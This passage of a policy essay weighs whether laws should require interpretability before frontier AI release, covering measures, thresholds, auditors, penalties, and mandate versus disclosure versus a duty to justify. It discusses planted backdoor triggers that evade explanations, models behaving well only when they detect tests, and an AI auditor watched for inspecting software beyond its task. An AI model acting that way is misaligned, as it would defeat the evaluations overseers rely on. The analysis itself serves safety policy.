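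Readers of these reports also see only what the company decides to show them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes the September essay's concession that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is the reason given for embedded evaluators, who could see what a report leaves out.

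### Five things a rule would need

A law requiring understanding before release would need a definition of understanding, a way to measure it, a threshold, an auditor with enough access, and a consequence for falling short.

The definition of understanding is the easiest part of such a rule to write. The rule could require a circuit-level explanation, but it would also have to name the behaviour to be explained. Nobody could comply with a requirement to explain a whole model, but explaining why it refuses to help with biological weapons is at least a bounded task. A regulator who followed Hubinger would also accept other kinds of explanation, which would make the rule more adaptable but compliance harder to judge.

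The main thing these proposals lack is a measure of understanding. Compact proofs offer an exact one, but only for very small networks, and more than one circuit can match the same behaviour. Orgad and colleagues observe that most of machine learning advances by beating agreed benchmarks, while interpretability has no clear signal of success. Many studies of language models explain how the model picks a single next word, but people use these models to write whole documents. On the AxBench benchmark, prompting and further training often controlled a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did.

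Even with an agreed measure of understanding, the threshold would be hard to set. Suppose a rule requires an explanation that correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's responses, and the model has a planted trigger that appears in one request in 100,000. An explanation that omits the trigger but is otherwise correct would be right 99.999% of the time and would pass. Raising the threshold to 99.9999% would exclude it, but would also exclude every explanation produced so far for a large network. A rule could instead weight responses by their potential harm, but the regulator would need to know in advance which ones were harmful.

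Access is easier to secure, since a law can order a company to admit auditors, and embedded evaluators would have access by agreement. A regulator also has to know whether its auditors are competent. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) shows how it might test them. The researchers planted flaws in models that predict medical risks and had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, audit them. The auditor could submit made-up patients and see the predictions, but not the weights. Flawed and clean models answered every query in the same format, so the auditor couldn't use the format to tell them apart. The researchers also kept every query and read those in which the auditor tried to inspect the software instead of testing the model, a sensible precaution when the auditor is an AI system.

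They repeated the audit with the weights available, but only for two networks without planted flaws. This can show whether access to the weights leads to false alarms, but not whether it helps an auditor find a planted flaw, which is what a regulator deciding how much access to require would most want to know.

The choice of penalty is more political than scientific. A fine of up to $1 million is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and the power to block a release is a much stronger threat. But blocking releases is harder to justify while the measure of understanding is unreliable, because a company could be stopped from releasing a model it had explained adequately, or allowed to release a dangerous one because an inadequate explanation scored well.

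### Objections and replies

Amodei objected in 2025 that the methods were too new, and that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability, so they could learn from one another and the public could see which were behaving responsibly. He also bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems within five to ten years, but warned that extremely capable AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, a legislature that waits for the methods to mature will act too late. His later support for binding tests doesn't resolve this problem, because those tests are for risk, for which measures already exist.

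Neel Nanda and the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind doubt that anyone can fully reverse-engineer a large network. Orgad and colleagues cite Nanda among those who want the field to aim for demonstrable results beyond understanding itself. The team's doubt is a strong argument against requiring a complete circuit-level explanation. It is a weaker argument against Hubinger's proposal, which requires only enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. But Hubinger admits that there may be no example yet of anyone understanding a model even that well.

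Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability is necessary in principle to fully establish a model's alignment, since alignment concerns the model's goals. They also doubt that behavioural tests alone could find every hidden trigger. One can accept both points and still oppose a mandate, because if neither behavioural tests nor present interpretability methods can establish alignment, requiring interpretability only adds a burden.

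Lan and colleagues think findings about a model's internals need their own auditing system before anyone relies on them in high-stakes decisions. The basic checks they suggest are to test an explanation on inputs chosen to break it, report the cases where it fails, and intervene on the network instead of relying on correlations. They also think an auditor should be able to trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Their precedents are the reporting rules for gene-activity experiments and GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence.

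They do not want these checks made law yet. They say an audit system should mature through use before people adopt or trust it, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. Companies would have a strong incentive to produce explanations that pass. Hubinger similarly fears that a weak standard for behavioural tests, once official, would become the definition of safety. His argument applies at least as strongly to a weak standard for understanding, because outsiders would find it harder to recognise as weak.

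Supporters of a requirement often appeal to other industries. Hubinger says people outside AI find it obvious that nobody should deploy a powerful system they don't understand, and that hardly any other industry would accept doing so. Medicine is an exception, since doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but these comparisons support different rules. Engineers can calculate why a wing will hold before anyone flies on it, while a drug company can win approval through trials without explaining how the drug works. Trials work for drugs partly because a drug has the same effect whether or not it is being tested, so how far the comparison with drugs holds depends on whether Hubinger is right about models that detect tests.

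### Mandate, disclosure or a duty to justify

The Federation of American Scientists proposes speeding up interpretability research, without setting duties for companies. Its *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* presents interpretability as a matter of national security and a way to find vulnerabilities in advanced systems. More research would help with any rule, but it would not require anyone to use the results.

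A rule binding on companies could take at least three forms. The last one in the table comes from *Declare and Justify*, which is about evaluations in general, not only interpretability.

| Form | What the developer must do | What happens if nobody understands the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Produce an explanation that passes a set test | It can't release the model | No reliable test exists for large models |
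| Disclosure | Publish what analysis it carried out and what it found | It can release the model and say so | The developer chooses what to report |
| Duty to justify | State the assumptions behind its safety claims and support them | It depends on whether other evidence supports those claims | Someone has to decide what support is adequate |

*Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that regulators require a company to halt development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger, or if the company can't adequately justify the assumptions behind those evaluations. Suppose a company says its model is safe because it never sabotaged its users' work in 5,000 tests. The company is assuming that the model's good behaviour wasn't merely a response to recognising the tests, and it would have to state and defend that assumption.

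The company could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use. It could also look for an internal feature that is active when the model detects a test, suppress it, and run the tests again. If sabotage appeared, the original result would no longer be evidence of safety. If nothing changed, that would be some support for the safety claim, although the researchers might have suppressed the wrong feature. This intervention is modest and well short of a circuit-level explanation, and the company would need it only because its safety claim depends on the model behaving the same way outside tests. A company whose model was too weak to do serious harm could rely on capabilities evaluations instead.

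A duty to justify therefore comes close to what Hubinger wanted, because it doesn't prescribe a method and becomes more demanding as the model becomes more capable. But *Declare and Justify* concedes that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well, so a strict regulator would have to stop a good deal of development immediately. A lenient regulator would accept weak arguments, which would reduce the duty to something close to disclosure.
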